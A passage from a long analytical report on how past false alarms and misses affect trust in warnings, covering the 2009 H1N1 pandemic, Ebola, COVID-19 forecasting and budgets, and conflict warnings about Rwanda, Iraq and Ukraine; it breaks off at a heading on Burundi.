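Because of the 1976 vaccinations, health agencies watched closely for Guillain-Barré syndrome in 2009. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, a study in seven European countries, found that the syndrome was about twice as common as usual in the six weeks after vaccination. *Lighting Strikes Twice*, a report on a patient who developed it twice, puts the added risk at 1 to 3 cases per million, far lower than in 1976. Few people were looking for narcolepsy, the more serious side effect. In 2010 doctors in Finland and Sweden noticed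 a rise in narcolepsy among children and teenagers who had received Pandemrix, one of the European vaccines. Finnish researchers estimated about one extra case for every 16,000 people vaccinated in that age group.

### Accusations of a fake pandemic

In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, introduced a motion on "faked pandemics" in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliament members. He blamed the bird flu and swine flu campaigns for damaging the credibility of health agencies. In June 2010 the Assembly adopted a report in which the British MP Paul Flynn accused WHO and governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear.

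The same month, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the BMJ that experts who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic vaccines and antiviral drugs had been paid by companies that made these products. WHO had not published these interests with the guidance. It was also keeping secret the names of the committee members advising Chan on the pandemic, supposedly to protect them from outside pressure. Critics also emphasized that in May 2009 WHO had removed a phrase from its website describing a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The formal phase definitions had never required many deaths, but removing the phrase just before declaring a pandemic looked bad.

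WHO asked an outside committee to review its performance. Fineberg, by then president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired it. In 2011 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing and no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy, the needlessly complex phases and the lack of a consistent measure of severity. The finding on commercial influence is reassuring but doesn't rule it out, since a company can shape an expert's opinions without leaving evidence of a particular bad decision. The strongest point in WHO's favour is that the virus had spread around the world, which was what phase 6 meant.

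The death toll was also higher than the roughly 18,500 deaths that laboratories had confirmed by August 2010, because most people who die of flu are never tested. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated that the virus had killed about 284,500 people in its first year (range 151,700 to 575,400), and that 80% of them were under 65. Lone Simonsen and colleagues estimated in 2013 that it had caused between 123,000 and 203,000 respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009. Ordinary seasonal flu kills a similar number each year, but mostly old people, so the pandemic took more years of life per death.

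### What happened to trust after 2009

France has the clearest evidence of lost trust. In national health surveys, the share of adults who viewed vaccination in general unfavourably rose from under 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. Seasonal flu vaccination among people at risk fell from about 60% in the winter of 2009–10 to 52% the next winter, and kept falling for several years. Attitudes had partly recovered by 2016, when about three-quarters of adults viewed vaccination favourably.

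In the United States, where officials had given a similar warning, seasonal flu vaccination rose slightly, from 41% of the population in 2009–10 to 43% in 2010–11. In Gallup polls, 61% of Americans rated the CDC's work as excellent or good in July 2009, and 60% did in 2013. The difference suggests that the warning alone did not cause the French collapse. The French government had bypassed family doctors and sent people to special vaccination centres, and the huge surplus became a political scandal. These events may explain the collapse, but the two countries differ in many other ways.

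There seem to be no comparable surveys of trust in WHO from before and after the pandemic, so the claim that it lost the public's trust in 2009 rests mostly on what critics and officials said at the time. As in the cry-wolf experiments, a loss of belief may have had little effect on what people did in the next emergency.

### New alert levels

In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It advised governments to base their actions on the risk in their own country rather than on the global phase alone. If governments wrote their vaccine contracts accordingly, a change in the global phase would no longer trigger national orders automatically. WHO later added a separate severity assessment that covers how easily the virus spreads, how ill it makes people, and how much strain it puts on health services and society.

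WHO's highest formal alarm for any disease was still the "public health emergency of international concern", which its director-general could declare for anything from a regional outbreak to a global catastrophe. After COVID-19, governments amended the International Health Regulations, the treaty behind these declarations, to add a higher level called a "pandemic emergency". They adopted the change in June 2024, and it took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though the United States rejected it. An outbreak of an infectious disease that is already an international emergency qualifies if it meets four further conditions:

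- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it has overwhelmed their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, fair and better coordinated international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The second and third conditions cover consequences, which were not part of the definition of phase 6. The 2009 pandemic would easily have met the first condition, but by June it was doubtful whether the virus would overwhelm many health systems. In late April, however, when reports from Mexico were alarming and there was little reliable data, a committee might well have judged the risk high. The regulations do not specify what probability counts as "high risk".

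## Ebola, COVID-19 and the rise and fall of pandemic budgets

In 2010 European politicians accused WHO of exaggerating a pandemic. Four years later critics complained that it had waited almost five months to declare an emergency over the largest Ebola outbreak on record. A miss ought to be better for a warning agency's budget than a false alarm, because governments then ask why they spent so little rather than why they spent so much. This was only partly true for WHO.

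### Five months without an alarm

Guinea reported 49 Ebola cases on 22 March 2014. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) called the outbreak unprecedented on 31 March, and WHO used the same word at a press conference in April. In June, MSF said the epidemic was out of control. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an international emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. This was a miss for WHO because its formal alarm came too late, months after a timely warning from MSF that hardly anyone acted on.

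The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), an outside review requested by WHO's member states, found that experienced WHO staff had reported how serious the crisis was, but that their messages either didn't reach senior leaders or didn't impress them. Ashish Jha, a member of a separate panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, called the delay "the most egregious failure", according to Splinter's *Before you pile on WHO for failing to curb Ebola*.

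The interim panel listed the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over H1N1 flu in 2009 as one reason for the delay. This is the clearest sign in the pandemic record that complaints about one alarm helped to delay the next, but the panel did not single it out from a long list of reasons. WHO also had poor data, worried about the affected countries' trade, and disliked confronting their governments. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails in which WHO officials discussed the last two concerns. Everyone else was slow partly because earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small. The largest had 425 cases, so another contained outbreak seemed likely.

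Countries also had reason not to report cases. More than 40 governments imposed travel or trade restrictions that WHO had not recommended, which punished the affected countries for reporting.

### The 1.4 million projection

In September 2014 a CDC team published the best-known forecast of the epidemic. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 without further intervention or changes in behaviour. The team suspected that health workers were recording only two in five cases, so they multiplied by 2.5 and got 1.4 million. They also wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" once governments carried out their newly announced aid plans.

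In November 2014, Nature ran a news story headlined "Models overestimate Ebola cases". By 11 January 2015 there were about 21,000 cases, according to the blog emptywheel (2015). The final count was about 28,600, with 11,300 deaths. Comparing that count with the forecast of 1.4 million ignores the forecast's condition and makes it look 50 times too high. The 1.4 million also included unreported cases, which the final count did not. The projection for reported cases was 550,000.

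Even so, crediting the response with preventing half a million cases would be too generous. The projection depended on about six more doublings after the end of September, when the model expected 8,000 cases. If cases had doubled every 30 days instead of roughly every 18, the same calculation would have given about 106,000. Over two weeks, the model came within 9% of the reported count in both countries, but the team extrapolated for nearly five months and itself suggested that three might be a more suitable limit.

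The team's other scenarios provide a better test, because they assumed that help would come. One assumed that treatment began expanding on 23 September and that 70% of patients were in treatment units by late December. It still projected a peak of 1,335 reported cases a day, whereas West Africa reported roughly a thousand a *week* at the worst. The response may have worked faster than the scenario assumed, but American treatment units can't explain much of the difference in Liberia. The New York Times reported that the eleven units the US military built there treated only 28 patients, because cases had fallen before most of them opened. Liberians had already begun to isolate the sick and bury the dead more safely. Some of the forecast disaster was therefore averted, but the forecast was also too gloomy, since frightened people change their behaviour whether or not foreign aid arrives. Emptywheel's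 verdict that the modelling was "incredibly accurate" is as hard to defend as Nature's headline.

### What the Ebola miss paid for

WHO was short of money when the epidemic began. It had cut its budget for outbreaks and crises from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15, after the financial crisis and while donors were more interested in chronic disease. Membership dues made up less than a quarter of its total budget, and donors specified how to spend most of the rest. Chan asked for a 5% increase in dues, but the member states refused in May 2015, when more than 11,000 people had died.

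Governments did agree to a contingency fund for outbreaks, which the panel wanted donors to build up to $100 million through voluntary contributions. WHO set up a new emergencies programme in 2016. The panel had also proposed an alert level below a full emergency so that WHO could raise the alarm sooner, but when governments amended the treaty in 2024, they added a level above a full emergency instead.

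In 2017 the World Bank launched an insurance scheme, financed partly by bonds, that would pay poor countries once an outbreak passed set thresholds. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo killed more than 2,000 people from 2018 to 2020, but the insurance did not pay out because too few people died in neighbouring countries. The scheme paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but its conditions included a twelve-week wait, and countries got nothing until the virus had spread around the world. The Bank then let the scheme lapse.

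Donors responded to the failure with money, but they preferred new funds and programmes to a larger core budget for the organisation that had missed the outbreak.

### A correct warning without a date

WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018 to check whether governments were keeping the promises they made after Ebola. The board's report *A World at Risk* came out in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed a new pneumonia. It warned of "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world's economy. It also set goals for governments to meet by September 2020.

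The warning came true, and the board was right that the world was unprepared. COVID-19 was less deadly than the board's example, which resembled a modern version of the 1918 pandemic. WHO estimates 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020. But the board's headline warning gave no date or probability. Pandemics had come about once every 25 years since 1918, so a board that repeated the warning every year would eventually be right, and the timing in 2019 was luck. If the next pandemic had come in 2040, the warning would have been just as sound, but people would probably have forgotten it.

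### The best-prepared country in the world

A month after the board's report, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second. President Trump cited the ranking at a press conference on 26 February 2020. Little more than two years later, over a million Americans had died of COVID-19 (Sharfstein and Lurie, 2023, *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*).

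In April 2020, GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replied that a top rank did not mean adequate preparation. It pointed out that the average score was only 40.2 and that the United States had ranked 175th on access to healthcare and scored zero on public confidence in government. This is a fair defence of the data but not of the total score, because adding up the parts lets excellent laboratories compensate for public distrust of government, and in an epidemic they may not. Sharfstein and Lurie cite evidence that trust in government affected how many people died. According to a summary on GHS Index's website, the index's makers later acknowledged that they had not anticipated such a poor response from high-scoring countries.

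Researchers have since compared the scores with what happened:

- Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation with deaths or with how fast countries detected the virus. WHO's own preparedness scores did no better.
- Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at major European countries. Early in the pandemic, better-prepared countries had *higher* death rates (a correlation of +0.52). By July 2021 the relationship had reversed (−0.55).
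- Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used excess deaths, which don't depend on how many people a country tests. Across 59 countries, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship weakened when they compared rich countries with rich countries and emerging economies with each other.

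The third result suggests that the index mostly measured wealth. Jang and colleagues used the 2021 edition, whose makers had already seen a year of the pandemic, so even this modest success isn't a fair test of the original. The index's categories for early detection and for political and social risks did help to predict deaths in 2021.

The ranking did harm because a president could use it as reassurance, but this doesn't seem to have ruined the index. The United States came first again in the second edition, published in 2021, as Devex's *World ‘dangerously unprepared’ for future pandemics, 2021 GHS Index finds* (2021) reports.

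### Forecasts a few weeks ahead

Once the pandemic had started, forecasters could make testable predictions every week. CDC and university researchers collected them in a shared Forecast Hub. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) scored 9.7 million forecasts of case numbers one to four weeks ahead. Its baseline forecast repeated the latest week's count. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the whole country. A forecast that combined the teams' entries was among the best.

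Each team also gave a range that should have contained the true number 95% of the time, but during the growth phases of three waves, those ranges contained it less than half the time. In the forecasts CDC posted in December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread rapidly, the combined range missed the reported number in most places, even one week ahead. CDC then stopped posting case forecasts. As with famine and war, the forecasts were least accurate when conditions were changing and people most needed them.

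European forecasters were also overconfident. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, 90% ranges for cases contained the true number only 62–69% of the time, whether people or models made them. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that some models beat a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead for deaths, but only over shorter periods for cases. Deaths are easier to forecast because most of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected. By the winter of 2024–25, England's health service had forecasts whose 90% ranges often contained about 90% of outcomes, according to *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, although an early rise in flu admissions still surprised the forecasters.

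The US government's spending on forecasting bore little relation to this record. It founded a Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics in 2021, the year CDC gave up on case forecasts. Congress gave the centre $50 million for 2023 and $41 million for 2024, and also took back $8.8 million. Experts thought the centre needed $100 million a year to keep working at the same level, according to Trust for America's Health (2024), a group that campaigns for public health spending.

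### Trust in health agencies since 2020

Two survey series cover most of the period. In *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024*, Melchinger, Omer and Malik (2025) asked Americans to rate their confidence in the CDC from 1 to 5 and counted those who answered 4 or 5. The polling organisation KFF (2026) asked whether people trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. TechTarget reports the earlier KFF totals.

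| Date | High confidence in CDC (Melchinger and colleagues) | Trust CDC on vaccines (KFF) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 82% | |
| May 2020 | 68% | |
| June 2022 | 56% | |
| September 2023 | | 63% |
| September 2024 | 60% | |
| September 2025 | | 50% |
| January 2026 | | 47% |

Confidence in CDC fell by 14 points in the first three months of the pandemic, before the agency had posted any case forecasts. That spring CDC botched its first coronavirus test and reversed its advice on masks, but the surveys can't separate their effects from those of everything else that was happening.

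Democrats kept their trust in CDC much longer than Republicans did. In early 2020, 90% of Republicans trusted CDC, according to KFF's president in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Poll Finds Public Trust in CDC At Its Lowest Point* (2026), though the question was worded differently then. By January 2026, 43% trusted it for vaccine information. Among Democrats, 88% trusted CDC on vaccines in September 2023, but only 55% did in January 2026, after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary and the government cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children. Among people who had heard about that change, 53% said it made them trust the agencies less and 14% said more.

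Democrats and Republicans saw the same forecasts fail, so forecast errors alone can't explain why their trust fell at different times. The errors might explain part of the Republican decline if Republicans paid more attention to them. Confidence in local health departments rose by 19 points between 2022 and 2024, which also suggests that people were not simply turning against everyone who had warned them about the virus. In July 2026, KFF found that about half of respondents trusted the CDC's vaccine information.

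### Twenty-five years of appropriations

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board described pandemic funding as "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during a threat and forget about it afterwards. The US record can be used to test this idea because Congress approved emergency money for each major scare. The table lists the amounts, not adjusted for inflation. The first figure comes from *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. It covers bioterrorism of all kinds and includes $1.1 billion for disease surveillance, hospitals and similar preparations.

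| Threat | Emergency money | Deaths in the US by then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | $2.9 billion (January 2002) | 5 |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2005 | $6.1 billion (December 2005 and June 2006) | 0 |
| H1N1 swine flu, 2009 | $7.7 billion (June 2009) | about 100 |
| Ebola, 2014 | $5.4 billion (December 2014) | 2 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | $8.3 billion (March 2020), then trillions in wider relief | about 12 |

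Regular preparedness funding shrank between emergencies. Federal preparedness grants to states fell from $940 million in 2002 to $651 million in 2016, and funding for a hospital programme fell from $515 million in 2004 to $255 million, HSToday reports. After inflation, the state grants lost nearly half their value. CDC's total budget grew by 4% in real terms from 2015 to 2024.

Funding fell more steeply after COVID-19. A programme that sequences the genes of viruses and bacteria received more than $1.7 billion in 2021, but its regular budget is $40 million a year. CDC spent over $500 million on a network that tests sewage for viruses, and the government proposed $20 million for it in 2025. In 2023 Congress also took back unspent pandemic money, including about $430 million for tracking diseases.

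International aid rose and fell in much the same way. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimates that aid for health in poorer countries was about $40 billion in 2019, peaked at about $80 billion in 2021 and fell to $39 billion in 2025. Less than 1% of the 2019 total went to pandemic preparedness. In 2022 donors created the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, to pay for laboratories, surveillance and health workers in those countries. WHO and the Bank had estimated that international funding for preparedness was $10.5 billion a year too low. The founding donors pledged about $2 billion in total, and when the fund asked for another $2 billion in 2024, it raised about half.

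### Accuracy, deaths or politics

Forecast accuracy explains very little of the rise and fall of pandemic budgets. Congress voted $6.1 billion for a bird flu pandemic that never came, then voted more for the next flu virus in 2009. That pandemic turned out to be mild, but Congress still funded the Ebola response five years later.

Fear of deaths at home fits the timing of this funding better than deaths themselves do. Few people in the United States had died when Congress approved any of these sums, and more than a million had died when it began taking money back. Ebola had killed thousands of West Africans before President Obama asked for $6.2 billion in November 2014, about five weeks after a traveller from Liberia became the first person diagnosed with Ebola in the United States. That case, in Dallas, was not his only reason, since he had already sent troops to Liberia. An alarming forecast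 can create fear of deaths at home whether or not it later proves accurate.

"Neglect" is a less accurate description than "panic", because Congress kept funding some of what it had started. In 2006 it created a permanent agency to develop vaccines and drugs, and Sharfstein and Lurie credit this long investment with much of the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines. State and local health departments fared much worse. They lost tens of thousands of workers after the 2008 financial crisis, for reasons unrelated to anyone's predictions. Politicians may find it easier to defend spending on stockpiles and vaccine contracts than on county nurses' salaries.

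Politics often decided the details of pandemic budgets. In 2016 Congress took more than seven months to approve $1.1 billion to fight Zika, partly because members disagreed about whether Planned Parenthood clinics could receive any of it. The 2023 clawback was part of a deal to raise the limit on government borrowing. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $11 billion in pandemic-era health grants, though courts blocked some of the cuts. It also proposed cutting CDC's budget by about half. Congress kept the budget near $9 billion for 2026, even though fewer than half of Americans by then trusted the agency on vaccines.

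The strongest evidence that politics influenced pandemic funding is what happened to WHO. In 2020 President Trump announced that the United States would leave, accusing WHO of mishandling COVID-19 and deferring to China. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in 2021. Trump ordered it again on the first day of his second term in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Both presidents were judging the same WHO performance in early 2020, but they made opposite decisions. WHO had to cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. In May 2025 the remaining members agreed to raise their dues by 20%, four times the increase they had refused after Ebola.

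## How a source's past errors affect belief in its next conflict warning

A government that hears of a coming war often can't check the evidence itself, so it has to decide how far to trust the source. This makes conflict warning a good case for studying how past errors affect belief. Researchers call the failure to act on an available warning the warning-response gap. Their standard example is Rwanda, though they disagree about how much warning there was.

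### What officials knew about Rwanda

In *Early Warning and Response*, their study of the international response for an intergovernmental evaluation of emergency aid to Rwanda, Howard Adelman and Astri Suhrke describe a long run of signals. In 1993 two human rights inquiries, one of them for the UN, concluded that the killings of Tutsi were genocidal and that the authorities were deeply involved. The UN Commission on Human Rights took little notice of its own report. On 11 January 1994 Dallaire sent a cable about his informant. UN staff put it in a black file to mark its gravity and circulated it to several departments, but senior officials doubted the information and made no plans for the worst case. They also repeatedly refused to let Dallaire search for hidden weapons.

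Adelman and Suhrke give several reasons for this. Diplomats were proud of the peace agreement that Rwanda's government and rebels had signed in August 1993, the UN mission in Somalia had gone badly, and other crises competed for attention. Officials had also become desensitised to mass killing in Rwanda and Burundi. The worst of Rwanda's earlier massacres, in 1963, had killed an estimated 10,000 people, while the genocide killed at least 500,000.

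Desensitisation differs from the cry-wolf effect in that the earlier reports of massacres had been true. Officials who expected more violence in 1994 expected it on the familiar scale, so they were misled even though their base rate was accurate.

### Indications and warnings

The political scientist Christoph Meyer doubted the common claim that leaders ignore plenty of good warnings. In *Warning about War* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto tested it on Rwanda, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. For their Rwanda chapter, *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), they checked the sources that other scholars cite as warnings of the genocide and found that most contained no actual warning. A report that a militia is training recruits is only an indication. It becomes a warning when someone tells a person who can act that the training may lead to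 mass killing. The three think readers who know what happened next tend to miss this difference.

Dallaire's cable supports both accounts. The informant believed that his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in twenty minutes, which should have alarmed anyone. But the subject line was a request to protect the informant, and Dallaire wrote that he couldn't entirely rule out a trap. He also said he planned to raid an arms cache within 36 hours. Officials in New York had to decide whether to allow a risky raid three months after militiamen in Mogadishu had killed 18 American soldiers. They forbade it and told him to take the matter to Rwanda's president, whose party ran the informant's militia.

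The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Adelman and Suhrke (1995), in *Early Warning and Conflict Management*, themselves caution that signals which were ambiguous at the time may look compelling afterwards. They think that nobody had combined the scattered information, and that the scale of the genocide surprised virtually everyone.

Meyer and his colleagues argue persuasively that a clearer statement in January of what the militias might do could have led someone to draw up a contingency plan. Their argument is weaker for April, when the Security Council voted to withdraw most of the peacekeepers two weeks into the killing. By then, information about the genocide was already available, ten Belgian peacekeepers had died, and the United States did not want another Somalia, so a better-written warning probably would not have changed many votes.

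### Warning as persuasion

In their chapter *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. They distinguish claims about knowledge, relevance and action, which roughly cover what is likely to happen, why it matters to the recipient, and what the recipient could do. A warning may contain any mix of these. An official may accept the knowledge claim but reject the action claim, so the absence of preventive action doesn't prove that nobody believed the warning.

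Whether officials accept a warning depends partly on who gives it. *Worse, Not Better?* (Brante, De Franco and colleagues, 2011), a study of early warning in the European Union, lists the usual ways to earn credibility: qualifications, experience of the country, and a record of good analysis. But officials also consider whose side the source is on. Neutrality helps, though an adviser with well-known opinions can be just as persuasive because listeners can correct for the bias. Political advisers may therefore have more influence than intelligence analysts, and officials may believe these advisers about a humanitarian disaster when they would discount the same message from a charity.

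A warning's content and delivery also affect whether officials believe it. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) advises warners to identify the officials who matter, build relationships with them, and adapt the content, timing and form of a warning to them. A German foreign ministry workshop, summarised in PeaceLab's *Early Warning/Early Action Lessons from Burundi and South Sudan* (2016), likewise concluded that warners and officials need to trust each other before the first warning. Officials who first hear from a warner during a crisis have no record by which to judge that person.

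In this theory, an organisation that rewards analysts for raising alarms will over-warn, and officials will stop listening. One that punishes alarms will under-warn, so its analysts never build a record that would persuade anyone to listen. Brante and colleagues think charities are more likely to over-warn, because their staff seldom suffer for bringing bad news and some charities earn money from services that are most needed when a conflict gets worse. They think analysts in multinational bodies are more likely to under-warn. A warning that suits one member state will offend another, so these analysts wait until events make the danger clear or weaken the message. The evidence comes from interviews and case studies, which can show that officials complain about over-warning but not how much it reduces their belief in later warnings.

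The book's conclusion, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), names six main influences on whether a conflict warning persuades:

- how hard the particular conflict is to diagnose;
- how much the recipient has at stake politically in the country;
- the ability and credibility of the warners inside government;
- whether a few capable and credible outsiders take up the cause;
- how many other problems are competing for attention;
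- the biases built into existing policy.

A warner's track record affects the third and fourth of these but has little effect on the rest. An analyst with a perfect record could still fail because the foreign minister is busy with another war, or has just signed a trade agreement with the government the warning is about.

This list is plausible and rests on extensive fieldwork. The chapter on charities alone, *Outside-In Warnings* (2019), draws on 154 interviews with people at charities and think tanks, 127 with journalists and officials, an analysis of published warnings about six conflicts, and a survey of people who received such warnings. But mass violence broke out in all four of the book's main cases, so they are much better suited to explaining why officials dismissed accurate warnings than to showing how a false alarm affects belief in the next warning.

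### Advice for warners

In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, a later article for practitioners, Meyer (2020) turned the research into advice. Experts tend to judge a claim by its evidence and methods, but senior officials have learned to look for the motive because they hear warnings all day, usually from people who want money. Meyer therefore suggests that a warner whom officials distrust should go through someone the officials trust, such as a scientist on an official committee, or sign a joint statement with others.

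Meyer also wants warners to commit to a likelihood, a time and a scale, because he found too many warnings vague or hedged. Brante, Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that honest forecasts of political events are uncertain, while officials want to know exactly what will happen and when. A probability with a date, such as a 20% chance of civil war by June, conveys the uncertainty and gives officials some of the precision they want.

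One of the most successful warnings in the research described the suffering a conflict would cause and how it would affect evangelical Christians at home and the government's chances of re-election. Comparisons with earlier crises can also help. Officials acted early on ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001 partly because they had just dealt with Kosovo. In early 2020, by contrast, European officials were planning for influenza, and many remembered the accusations that Britain had overreacted to swine flu in 2009. Meyer thinks this may be one reason they underestimated the coronavirus, though he doesn't try to separate it from the other reasons.

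Warnings are received better when they come with practical options, but an option that officials consider absurd can discredit the person who proposes it. Meyer and Otto advise organisations that can't offer credible policies to focus on good reporting. Some warners also have to take personal risks. Mukesh Kapila, the UN's senior official in Sudan, risked his career in 2004 by speaking about Darfur on BBC radio.

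### From Iraq to Ukraine

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments, citing their intelligence agencies, said that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In the autumn of 2021 the same agencies concluded that Russia was preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but most of Europe didn't believe them.

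For a Guardian investigation that the Taipei Times reprinted in 2026, Shaun Walker interviewed more than 100 officials and other insiders from Ukraine, Russia, Europe and the United States. In November 2021 Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's intelligence chiefs in Brussels on a possible Russian invasion of Ukraine. The head of Britain's MI6 supported her, but most of those present were sceptical. One European foreign minister had a heated conversation with Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, about the 2003 claims that Iraq had banned weapons, and told him, "I was one of those who believed you." John Foreman, Britain's defence attaché in Moscow, had no doubt that European reluctance was a legacy of Iraq.

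Secrecy made the Americans' reputation matter more, because governments that can't inspect the evidence for a warning can judge it only by the record of whoever issued it. The Americans shared an unusual amount of intelligence, but they often hid where the most sensitive material came from to protect their sources. The foreign minister remembered the message as "You have to take our word for it."

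The agencies had also sounded an alarm in April 2021, when they had intelligence that Vladimir Putin might use a speech to make the case for military action. President Biden telephoned him and proposed a summit, the speech was milder than expected, and a day later the Russian army announced that its exercises near Ukraine were over. An attack seemed to have been averted, although Putin had probably only postponed it. The following winter, Biden told allies that the invasion could come on 16 February 2022, and it came on the 24th. Eight days is a small error for a forecast of war, but a sceptical ally could have spent the week after the 16th thinking the Americans had been wrong again.

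### Other reasons for disbelief

Many of the officials Walker interviewed gave reasons for doubting the warning that had nothing to do with Iraq. The French ambassador in Kyiv said that France had the same information about the troops but reached a different conclusion about what Putin was thinking. European analysts thought an invasion would fail and that Putin was rational enough to see this. Even if only 10% of Ukrainians fought, as Russia estimated, that would be 4 million people, far too many for the force on the border. Poland's intelligence service had good information about the troops in Belarus. They were mostly new recruits short of fuel and ammunition, and the service took them for a diversion.

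Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskiy, feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy even if Russia never attacked. Officials in Paris and Berlin were telling him the warnings were nonsense. He turned down his army commander's requests for martial law, and in January he told Ukrainians not to stock up on food.

A simple calculation shows how a source's reputation and a listener's prior beliefs combine. Suppose an agency would give a warning like this one before 90% of real invasions. A minister who trusts the agency thinks it would also give one in 5% of the cases where no invasion was coming. A minister who remembers Iraq puts that figure at 20%. Bayes' rule then gives the following results, all from invented numbers:

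| Chance of invasion before the warning | After it, if the minister trusts the agency | After it, if the minister remembers Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 19% |
| 1% | 15% | 4% |

Distrust of the agency makes a large difference in both rows, but so does how likely the minister thought an invasion was before the warning. A minister who trusts the agency but had thought an invasion almost unthinkable ends up giving it a 15% chance, less than the 19% given by one who distrusts the agency but had thought an invasion merely unlikely. Many Europeans could therefore have disbelieved the warning even without any memory of Iraq.

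The pattern across countries also suggests that Iraq was a secondary cause of the allies' doubts. France and Germany had opposed the Iraq war and doubted the warning about Ukraine. Poland and Estonia had sent troops to Iraq, but while Estonia's foreign intelligence service agreed with the Americans about Ukraine, Poland's did not until the last two weeks before the invasion. It changed its mind partly because of new intelligence about the troops in Belarus, and the CIA's reputation can't have improved much in that time. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought the allies had seen overwhelming evidence but were convinced that an invasion made no sense. These are all recollections, though, and officials who were badly wrong may prefer to remember having a good reason for their doubts.

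Disbelief did the most damage when people took it as a reason to do nothing. Under the cost-loss rule, even the 4% in the table would justify cheap precautions. In January, a few Ukrainian military intelligence officers rented safe houses around Kyiv and withdrew large amounts of cash, under cover of a month-long exercise that they had to extend when no invasion came. But Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, flew into Kyiv the night before the attack and declined a place in his embassy's midnight evacuation convoy because he had meetings the next day. Polish intelligence officers had to help get him out.

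Martial law would have been much more expensive. The army commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, says Ukraine suffered badly without it. But one general in military intelligence thinks an early alarm would have made millions flee and the country would probably have fallen.

### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

The American and British agencies also made a serious error when they expected Russia to take Kyiv within a couple of weeks, leaving the West to help a resistance movement. They had learned a great deal about Russia's plans but relied too heavily on Russia's estimates of its own strength. Analysts may also have overcorrected for Kabul, which had fallen to the Taliban six months earlier, faster than American officials expected.

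This mistake affected what governments did. In November 2021 Ukraine's defence minister asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons, and the Americans refused. The minister compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, who gets pity but no expensive medicine. European services correctly judged that Russia couldn't simply install a new government in Kyiv, but they wrongly assumed that Putin knew this too.

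Most people nevertheless remember the warning as a triumph. Walker calls the invasion a redemptive moment for the two countries' agencies, and American officials told him that many partner services gained new respect for them and wanted to work more closely with them. Those officials had their own reputation at stake, and Walker adds that the new interest may not have lasted into Donald Trump's second presidency. But their claim is believable, because everyone could see that the invasion had happened, while few people outside government knew how the agencies had expected the war to go.

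US intelligence agencies seem to have lost credibility over Iraq, but not funding. The national intelligence budget rose from $43.5 billion in 2007 to $53.1 billion in 2010, while the country was fighting two wars. After the missed forecast of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, France's head of military intelligence lost his post within weeks, reportedly because of his service's poor briefings on the invasion. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, kept his post until 2025.

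### Burundi in 2015 and 2016

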